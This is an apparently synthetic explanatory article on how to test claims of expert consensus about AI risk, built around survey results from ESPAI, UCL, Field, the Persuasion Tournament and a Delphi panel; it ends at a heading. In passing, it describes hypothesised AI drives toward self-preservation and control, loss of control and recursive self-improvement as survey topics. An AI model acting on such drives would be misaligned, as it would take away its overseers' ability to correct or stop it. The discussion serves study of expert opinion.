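# Is there an expert consensus on preventing AI risk early? How to measure expert concern and what the evidence shows

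## What a claim of expert consensus says and how to test it

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence systems cause serious harm through misuse, through failure, or by changing work and society for the worse as they spread. Researchers, company staff and officials spend more time on the subject than they did ten years ago. Governments have held a series of international summits on AI since 2023. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. People often infer from this growing engagement among academics and policymakers that experts now agree the world should reduce AI risk early, before serious harm occurs.

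Some researchers assert that conclusion, or something close to it, and others deny it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) refers to "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human interests) is a significant threat that somebody should address. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes an international halt to progress toward superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam writes for a team at University College London that "Our survey suggests not." Only 3% of the researchers surveyed named existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control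 over the future) as their greatest worry.

The evidence on the two sides conflicts less than the conclusions do. Scher and colleagues support their claim by citing an article in *Science*, a 2023 public statement about extinction risk, one prominent scientist's estimate, and a survey. In that survey, a large minority of researchers (38%) gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans on all tasks. Karanam's 3% leaves out everyone who worries about extinction but worries about something else more. A researcher who worries more about fraud may still put the chance of extinction at 10%, and would then belong to the 38% but not the 3%. Neither percentage measures support for acting before harm occurs.

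### Four claims in one sentence

The inference from engagement to consensus runs together four claims, and each can be true while the others are false:

1. Attention to AI risk has grown.
2. Concern about AI risk has grown.
3. Experts agree about the risk.
4. Experts agree on acting early.

Counts of papers, hearings, laws, signatures and summit delegations are evidence of attention, but poor evidence of what anyone thinks. For example, a count of American vice presidents who spoke at AI summits would treat Kamala Harris and J.D. Vance the same, though *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) shows how their speeches differed. At the 2023 summit in Britain, Harris spoke of addressing the full spectrum of AI risk, including threats to humanity as a whole. At the 2025 summit in Paris, Vance said "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" and turned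 to opportunity instead.

Showing that concern has grown requires asking comparable people the same question at two dates and getting more worried answers the second time. Average concern can rise while disagreement widens, if one group becomes more worried and the other does not change its view. A claim that experts agree about the risk therefore needs separate evidence, which is the full distribution of answers that one defined group gives to one stated proposition.

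Agreement that AI risk deserves concern does not imply agreement on acting early. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If everybody answered both questions, at least one respondent in five agreed with both statements, so an expert can think the risks deserve concern and still think others exaggerate them. Field also asked when the world should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the survey as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists, and found little consensus within or between professional groups. The sample is small, and only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, so the percentages are a weak guide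 to what AI experts in general think.

Conversely, people can back a measure without sharing a view of the risk. Scher and colleagues note that someone might support a halt without worrying about misalignment at all, because a halt would also hold off mass unemployment and geopolitical instability.

Direct evidence on early action comes from questions about named measures, which even large studies can omit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts how severe each of 24 kinds of AI risk was, who was vulnerable and who was responsible. It did not ask which mitigations would work or which ones anyone should adopt. The experts did expect all 24 risks to become less severe if governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", which suggests some faith in mitigation. But the researchers deliberately kept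 that description short, and they acknowledge that experts may have had different policies in mind.

### The terms of the claim

An expert is someone who meets a stated test of knowledge about AI or its harms, and the tests vary. Saeri and colleagues required at least two years in a relevant role or three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. Field accepted people with graduate coursework in machine learning or a year of professional experience in it. Many engineers would pass Field's test but fail the one Saeri and colleagues used.

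Concern is a judgement that AI could cause serious harm. Researchers measure it by asking experts for a probability, a rating, or a ranking against other worries, and the choice of measure affects the result. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth when experts picked their top three concerns and twentieth when they estimated severity. Engagement is visible activity on AI risk, regardless of the person's view, so the speeches by Harris and Vance both count.

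Consensus means agreement on a stated proposition by a large majority of a defined group, with little serious dissent. No rule fixes how large the majority must be. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviewed 287 studies that used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers questions over several rounds and sees the group's responses in between. Of these studies, 81% defined consensus as a percentage of agreement. Whether a group reaches a given percentage can depend on the rating scale. In one comparison described in the review, researchers applied the same 75% cut-off to scales of three, five and nine points, and found the least consensus on the five-point scale and the most on the nine-point scale. The scales also differed in how many points counted as agreement, a detail that headlines tend to omit.

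Saeri and colleagues, who also used the Delphi method, set a strict threshold for consensus in their ratings of vulnerability and responsibility. At least 90% of answers had to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% had to match it exactly. The panel met this threshold on some questions, agreeing for most of the 24 risks that developers of general-purpose AI bear high responsibility. The same people differed widely when asked for their top three concerns, and only 26.8% of them chose the most popular one, weapons and cyberattacks.

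Surveys on settled scientific questions show how much agreement to expect from a consensus. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2023) asked scientists in 12 countries whether science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Of the 6,807 who answered, 93.2% agreed. The paper also cites studies that found agreement of 97% or higher on human-caused global warming. A few percent of scientists will dissent on almost any question, so it would be unfair to demand unanimity about AI, but a 60 to 40 split is still far below both benchmarks.

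According to *Measuring social consensus* (2024), a committee or a set of gatekeepers usually declares a scientific consensus without polling scientists. Climate science has an elaborate version of such a committee in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors debate until they agree on wording and record any remaining disagreement. Bommasani, who defines scientific consensus more narrowly as general agreement based on accumulated rigorous evidence, knew of no established process of this kind for AI policy, but was writing before the United Nations formed its scientific panel on AI. The *International AI Safety Report* cannot serve as proof that experts want early action, even though more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Its purpose is to synthesise research, it makes no specific policy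 recommendations, and its contributors "differ on some points".

Preemptive mitigation means acting to reduce a risk before the harm has occurred or before anyone has shown it to be likely. Early action therefore has to rest on thin evidence. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that "pre-emptive risk mitigation measures" may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes another part of the same passage, which says that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or make mitigation impossible if capabilities leap suddenly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the alternative to preemption "observe and mitigate". It rejects that approach for severe harms but defers some risks until more evidence is available.

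Early measures also differ in how much they commit people to, so a claim that experts support early action means little unless it specifies the action. A rule requiring companies to disclose their safety tests and a worldwide ban on training large models are both preemptive. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that postponing rules for transparency and accountability because they are "not evidence-based" is counterproductive. It also quotes seventeen researchers who want a high standard of evidence where policy is "highly committal". People who hold these two views could well agree about disclosure but disagree about a ban.

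### Which risk the experts had in mind

"AI risk" covers harms that have little in common. Bengio and colleagues sort the emerging risks of general-purpose AI into three groups:

- Malicious use takes in fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions run from ordinary unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code, to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".
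- Systemic risks come from wide deployment. The main examples are job losses and a weakening of people's ability to think and choose for themselves.

Saeri and colleagues used a broader list of 24 risks, which also includes discrimination, loss of privacy, false information, environmental harm and the concentration of power.

The evidence is stronger for some of these harms than for others. Investigators have documented AI-assisted scams and cyberattacks. Researchers studying loss of control rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to pose that risk. Experts can therefore agree that AI helps criminals while disagreeing about whether it could escape human control. Reporting their agreement about crime as agreement about "AI risk" wrongly implies that they also agree about extinction.

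Readers may also take "catastrophic" to mean extinction. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments added no further mitigations. In that study, catastrophic outcomes included those causing more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. Humanity would survive a disaster that caused a $100 billion loss. The result is strong evidence of concern about large-scale harm, but not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

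### Median and mean

Surveys tend to boil hundreds of answers down to one number. Suppose five researchers estimate the probability that AI causes human extinction, and they answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 90%. The median is the middle answer when the answers stand in order, which here is 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are:

(1 + 2 + 5 + 10 + 90) / 5 = 21.6%

If the most worried researcher moves from 90% to 10%, the mean falls to 5.6% and the median stays where it was.

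The same thing happens in real surveys. In the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the research group AI Impacts asked authors at leading AI conferences how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A writer could make researchers look alarmed by quoting the mean or calm by quoting the median, and either figure would be accurate. The median is the middle respondent's answer, while the mean is the probability a decision-maker gets by giving every answer equal weight, so a few very high answers can raise the mean considerably.

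Neither number measures agreement. Five researchers who all answer 5% have the same median as the five whose answers run from 1% to 90%, but only the first group agrees.

### The order of checks

Anyone who meets a claim of expert consensus on AI risk can test it in this order:

1. Find out who counts as an expert, and who chose them.
2. Read the exact question, including which harm it names. Then look at how many people replied and how widely their answers spread.
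3. If the claim is that concern has risen, check that the later survey reached the same sort of people as the earlier one.
4. For an open letter or public warning, work out what a signature commits the signer to.
5. Treat papers, budgets, hearings and laws as evidence of attention until something else connects them to belief.
6. Look for a question about a specific early measure.
7. Where experts share an estimate of the risk and still disagree about acting early, find the assumption that divides them.
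8. Ask whether the experts reached their view independently and on good evidence, because that decides how much weight their agreement deserves.

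## Choosing which experts to count

Estimates of the chance that AI ends human life or human control of the future range from well under 1% to about 50%. Some of that range comes from differences in the questions, but much of it comes from differences in who answers them. There is no exam or licence for expertise in AI risk, and writers who cite "experts" usually mean one of five groups: authors at machine-learning conferences, staff of the companies that build frontier AI, AI safety researchers, scholars of AI governance, or superforecasters, who have an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments.

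No single group of experts covers the whole subject. Forecasting extinction from AI requires judging how capable AI will become, whether its makers will be able to control it, and whether a system that escaped control could win a struggle against billions of people spread over the planet. A machine-learning researcher has an advantage in judging capability but no obvious advantage in judging the struggle, which has more to do with geopolitics and logistics.

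### What each group knows and how people join it

Conference authors know how current AI systems work because they build and test them. The best reason to poll them is that their opinions about risk have little effect on whether they are included, since they qualify by getting a paper through peer review, usually on a subject unrelated to catastrophe. But someone can train models for years without reading much about how to control them. In Field's 2025 survey, where most respondents were academic researchers, 58% had never heard of scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) or knew only the name. Career choice may also matter, because people who expect AI to end badly have a reason not to build it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions this career selection as a possible reason for lower estimates among researchers.

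Staff at frontier AI companies see new models months before the public does. They are also paid by firms whose value depends on investors believing that very powerful AI is coming. To join, they had to be good at the work and want to do it at such a company, which is easier for someone who believes in the goal.

Safety researchers know the arguments for and against catastrophic risk best, though those in Field's sample were less familiar with some standard machine-learning concepts than academics were. Many safety researchers chose their work because they were already worried about AI.

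Governance scholars study laws, institutions and companies' incentives, and generally rely on others for technical judgements. They make up more of some expert panels than a headline would suggest. *Wave 2* (2025), a report from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), covers 277 experts, of whom 97 were research staff at policy think tanks and only 63 were computer scientists. The Delphi panel of 272 experts run by Saeri and colleagues was also mixed. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists risk and governance practitioners from financial services and other large companies, alongside university researchers and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes. People usually join such panels because they have worked on AI governance or risk, and people who think the risks are trivial have little reason to do that work.

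Superforecasters are selected for their forecasting scores, so their opinions about AI do not affect whether they are included. Most are not AI specialists. They earned their reputation mainly on political and economic questions that resolved within a short time, and there is little evidence on whether their skill extends to forecasting a new technology decades ahead.

Self-selection, in which people's views influence whether they join a group, can have a large effect. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 machine-learning researchers think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe and the other 900 do not. If 10% of the worried researchers move into safety research and 1% of the others do, the new field has 10 worried members and 9 unworried ones. More than half of the field is now worried, compared with a tenth of the original profession, though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. The worried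 researchers might still be right, and they may have become worried because they had thought about the problem for longer. But an outsider cannot use the share of worried people in the field to judge whether they are right.

### How far the answer moves with the group

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The question did not mention AI, so the figures also cover causes such as nuclear war, though the rest of the survey dealt mainly with AI.

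Respondents also meant different things by disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not have counted it as disempowerment if humanity deliberately empowered a successor species that kept many human values. The organisers cautioned that the sample probably leans toward people who had already concluded that these risks deserve dedicated attention. A critic within the field guessed that the people invited represent perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

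*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) provides a much better comparison between groups. It describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered the same questions from June to October 2022. They worked in teams and had incentives to be accurate and persuasive. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much.

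The experts were also gloomier about the future in general. The organisers' *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* puts the median estimated chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6% among domain experts and 1% among superforecasters. Self-selection may explain some of this gap. Effective altruism is a movement that gives extinction risk a high priority, and about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

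Accuracy so far does not settle which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 tournament questions whose answers were known by 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given that outcome an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. But across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own domain were about equally accurate. Forecasters' short-run accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk.

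Superforecasters do think some kinds of AI harm are likely. In a survey from May and June 2026, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median member of the public 35%. In 2022, superforecasters had been much less worried than experts about extinction, but when the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

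The audience at a public event can report more concern about AI risk than any professional group. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* analyses the 89 attendees who completed surveys before and after the talk. Only eight were faculty or academic researchers, and half worked outside academia. Before the talk, the median attendee put the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI in the 40–60% band, and 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2024, only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the same statement. The two years between the surveys may explain part of that difference, but the attendees had also chosen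 to attend a talk about extinction from AI.

| Group and date | Outcome | Time limit or condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at AI conferences, 2023 (ESPAI) | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No time limit | 5% |
| AI experts in the Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | By 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Same as for the tournament's AI experts | By 2100 | 0.38% |
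| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100, if AI progress to 2030 is slow or rapid | 2% if slow, 10% if rapid |
| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience before the talk, 2026 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No time limit, companies largely unimpeded | 40–60% band |

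The two tournament rows are the only ones that differ solely in who answered. The safety leaders' 25% is more than eight times the tournament experts' 3%, but the safety leaders' question also covered disempowerment and causes other than AI. They also answered more than three years later, after AI had improved faster than the tournament's forecasters expected. People answering the Harvard question had to assume that outside intervention would do little to hold companies back, which probably raised their answers. The choice of group clearly matters a great deal, but comparing all the rows in the table doesn't show how large its effect is.

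### Does knowing more make people more worried?

Safety researchers sometimes reply that they are more worried because they know more. If so, their answers should carry more weight than those of colleagues who have not read the safety literature. Field's survey is the most direct attempt to measure how knowledge relates to worry.

Field emailed 1,090 people. Most were authors at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and the rest included about 100 doctoral students, around 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the project. Of the 111 who replied, two thirds were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

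Most respondents (77% in the body of the paper, 78% in its abstract) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This result hardly depends on the ten safety researchers, because even if all of them agreed, so did about 75% of the other respondents. The groups differed much more on a stronger statement, that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and industry staff 3.6.

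Field found that opinions clustered into two outlooks. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool that had no goals of its own and that people could always turn off if it misbehaved. Others saw future AI as an agent that would develop drives toward self-preservation and control. Respondents with the tool outlook tended to want AGI sooner and to be less familiar with the AI safety literature.

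Field tested familiarity with several terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that capable agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. A system that runs a warehouse and a system that proves theorems would both do worse without electricity, so both have a reason to protect the supply. In the detailed results, 21% of respondents knew the concept well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The abstract overstates this unfamiliarity by reporting that only 21% had heard of the concept. Some respondents who did not know the term may also have met the idea, since 51% of all respondents agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

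Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. But sceptics would also be less familiar with the research if people who were already worried were more likely to seek it out. Researchers could test these explanations by checking whether sceptics become more worried when they learn the arguments, and whether familiarity is still linked to concern among people who did not choose their field because of the risk.

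The link between familiarity and concern in Field's data is weak. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks. Squaring that figure shows that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The correlation between familiarity and agreement that researchers should be concerned was 0.09, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. The calculation also pools all the professions, so ten safety researchers who know the vocabulary and are far more worried than everyone else could produce much of a −0.23 correlation by themselves.

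Field also ran an experiment in which respondents read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article that avoided AGI and existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and people learn much less from a few minutes with an excerpt than from studying the literature.

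The Harvard talk had a clearer effect, mostly on newcomers. Attendees who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points, and those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3. Of the ten who rated their familiarity as expert, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. There was no comparison group, and attendees answered right after hearing an advocate, so some of the rise could be politeness or a passing impression. The answers from before the talk are better evidence of whether knowledge raises concern. If it did so steadily, the well-read attendees should have arrived more worried than the newcomers, but the survey found no significant relationship between prior exposure and initial estimates. This evidence is also imperfect, because newcomers who choose to attend such a talk are probably more worried than newcomers who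 stay home.

Sceptics in the Persuasion Tournament had much longer to hear the case. Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion, despite incentives to share the best arguments. Some participants later complained of low-effort debate in their teams, so this was not a perfect test of persuasion, but it still counts against the idea that superforecasters gave low estimates only because nobody had explained the danger to them.

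On balance, self-selection explains this evidence better than the claim that knowledge raises concern, at least for people who have already formed a view. Some people do seem to become more concerned when they first hear the case for worry. A study that surveyed researchers before they read the safety literature and again several years later would be a much better test.

### Why company and academic researchers diverge

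Self-selection also complicates the choice between company staff and academics. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The interviews covered automated AI research and the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Twenty of the 25 researchers placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, researchers worried that it would amplify other AI risks, and in 17 they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

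Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found their 25 interviewees through papers on the subject, relevant conference workshops, professional contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees, so the sample was not random. They looked for contrarians, but researchers who had never thought about the subject had little chance of taking part. They make no claim about consensus among AI researchers in general.

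Interviewees could rank the risk highly without being certain it would materialise. Sixteen expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, so at least 11 of the 20 who ranked the risk among the gravest expressed such doubts.

Seven interviewees worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were in academia (three professors, one postdoctoral fellow and five doctoral students). Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. Most of the interviewees who showed little concern were academics. Company researchers said they regularly discussed the subject at work and their leaders encouraged it, whereas one doctoral student said that raising it in academia risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".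 These groups are too small to show how wide the divide is among researchers generally.

In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, an essay on the same interviews, Field (2026) reports three explanations the interviewees gave for the divide: believers are more likely to leave academia for AI companies, company researchers see progress first-hand, and companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate that progress to investors. Company researchers' views deserve extra weight if first-hand experience is the main cause, but not if the main cause is hype or the movement of believers.

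In the tournament, domain experts underestimated AI progress less than superforecasters did, which is some evidence that experience helps. Hype explains confident timelines better than it explains why a researcher speaking anonymously would call the automation of their own job a grave danger. It therefore seems reasonable to give company researchers extra weight on what AI will soon be able to do, but not on whether humanity would survive it, because people who forecast near-term developments well in the tournament held no distinctive view of long-term risk. Academics also face professional pressures. One professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where a person who does not criticise seems not to know enough.

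### Naming the group

Anyone who claims a consensus should replace the word "experts" with the criterion for including people, and say who chose them, how many answered and when. For example, "AI experts see a 25% chance of doom" would become "59 attendees of a 2026 summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100". Readers can then see why a different group might answer differently.

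Pooling several groups does not solve this problem, because the pooled median depends on how many people the organisers recruited from each group. A panel with more think-tank staff than computer scientists can have a different median from one with the proportions reversed, even if no individual's view changes.

The unqualified phrase "AI experts agree" needs a stricter test, which is that several of the groups agree when counted separately. At least one should be a group that people join for reasons unrelated to their views on AI risk, such as conference authors or superforecasters. The statement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks might pass, since safety researchers, academics and industry staff each tended to agree with it in Field's small sample. A claim that experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% or more would fail, because the median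 estimate was 3% among the tournament's AI experts and less than 1% among its superforecasters.

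## Reading a survey result: wording, non-response and spread

What a survey shows about expert opinion depends on which experts are asked, how the question is worded, who replies and how far the replies differ. Three surveys show how much these things matter: the 2023 round of ESPAI, the University College London (UCL) survey in which 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, and the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. People quote all three results as the expert view of AI risk, but the survey questions were different.

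### ESPAI: asking for probabilities

AI Impacts ran the 2023 round of ESPAI from 5 to 24 October. The researchers looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). They found 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work.

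To keep the survey short, the researchers put most questions to only a random subset of respondents. But nearly everyone answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines will exist, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

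Nearly all respondents also answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". All three began "What probability do you put on" but differed in the cause or the deadline. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) give the wordings and results in the paper's preprint, which has the same title.

| What respondents judged | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
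|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances causing" extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances causing" it "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

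A journalist could truthfully report that either 38% or 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

### What the wording changed

Respondents were assigned an extinction question at random, so the three groups should have held much the same views. If their answers differ by more than chance can explain, the difference is a framing effect, meaning it was caused by the wording rather than by different views.

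The answers in the table are clearly inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so answers to the loss-of-control question should have been no higher than answers to the general one. Instead, the median was twice as high and the mean was 3.2 percentage points higher. Based on the sample sizes and the variation in the answers, the gap in means is about 2.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. A likely explanation is that people find a specific story easier to picture than a broad category, and so judge it more probable.

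The hundred-year limit made less difference. It lowered the mean by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. Either most respondents who fear such an outcome expect it within a century, or they paid little attention to the limit.

The lowest mean, 9%, is harder to explain. Almost the same people averaged between 14% and 19% on the extinction questions, yet for the 9% question they had to assume that very powerful machines existed, which should have raised their answers. They probably gave a lower figure because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which made them think about the alternatives. Some may also have imagined forms of disempowerment that they would not call extremely bad.

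Wording had a larger effect on forecasts of timing. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how likely high-level machine intelligence was by given years, and asked the other half how many years it would take for the probability to reach given levels. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. Respondents also gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks by 2047 but all occupations only by 2116, although an occupation is roughly a set of tasks.

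The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found the most extreme framing effect, in a test of college graduates. Some graduates first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those given in the ordinary format. If AI researchers reacted the same way, their 5% estimate would mean very little.

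AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods gives several reasons to doubt that they would. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million but felt they had to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain as rounding up a tiny number. And respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so had probably come across other small risks, gave slightly higher answers than the rest. These points make it unlikely that 5% is a rounding error, but they do not show what AI researchers would say in the other format. An easy way to test that directly would be to give a random half of the next sample the lightning example.

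The median is the most stable of these results, at 5% or 10% under all four wordings. The mean ranged from 9% to 19.4%, so any citation of the 16.2% figure should include the question that produced it.

### The UCL survey: asking for one worry

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at UCL object to asking for probabilities at all. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they argue that ESPAI treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and did not let them frame the risks in their own way. Their own survey included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

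The team found researchers through arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before or alongside formal publication. It emailed a random sample of 99,516 people who had written one or more of 43,325 papers posted in four AI-related categories between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and respondents were not paid. This population was broader than ESPAI's because it included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. About 77% of those whose answers the team analysed worked in universities or research organisations.

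The stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. Only 5,318 people finished it, or 5.3% of those invited, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3%. ESPAI's 15% rate hardly changes if only people who finished are counted, because 14% of the people AI Impacts reached did so. Headline response rates often differ in whom they count, so it is safer to recalculate them.

The open question drew 3,718 answers. The team tried topic-modelling software without success, then sorted the answers by hand. One researcher drew up 65 categories from a tenth of the answers, and the group refined these to 51. Each answer could belong to up to three categories. Malicious use was the most common (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk got 3.4%.

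The 3.4% for existential risk depends on how the coders defined their categories. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, though one respondent in the disempowerment category feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems grow more capable, which ESPAI's extinction questions would have covered. Adding these two categories to existential risk gives at most 8.4%, since some answers may fall into more than one. Adding "advanced AI" and unspecified "safety" fears as well gives at most 12%. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" for this reason.

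Regrouping the answers also raises other totals, since nearly a quarter mentioned some kind of misuse, overuse or uncritical use. However the answers are grouped, a large majority of these researchers named something other than AI escaping human control.

### Why 3% and 5% do not conflict

UCL's 3% is the share of respondents who named existential risk, while ESPAI's 5% is the median probability that respondents gave for extinction. If every researcher put the chance of extinction at 5% but worried more about false information, ESPAI's median would be 5% and UCL's share would be 0%.

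ESPAI's respondents resemble this imaginary group. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of them how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came top, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were wrong came seventh when the researchers ranked the scenarios by extreme concern. Disinformation also came top when the UCL team asked its respondents to pick AI's likely harms from a list.

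Both samples were also fairly optimistic. In ESPAI, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. In the UCL survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Although the two teams disagree about method, both found that researchers worried most about misuse and false information, and that many would not rule out something far worse.

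Naming extinction in a question can make respondents think of it when they otherwise would not have. UCL's open question avoids that bias, so the 3% is good evidence that extinction is not what researchers think of first. O'Donovan and colleagues can fairly contrast that with the prominence of extinction in public debate.

### The Delphi study: rating risks in rounds

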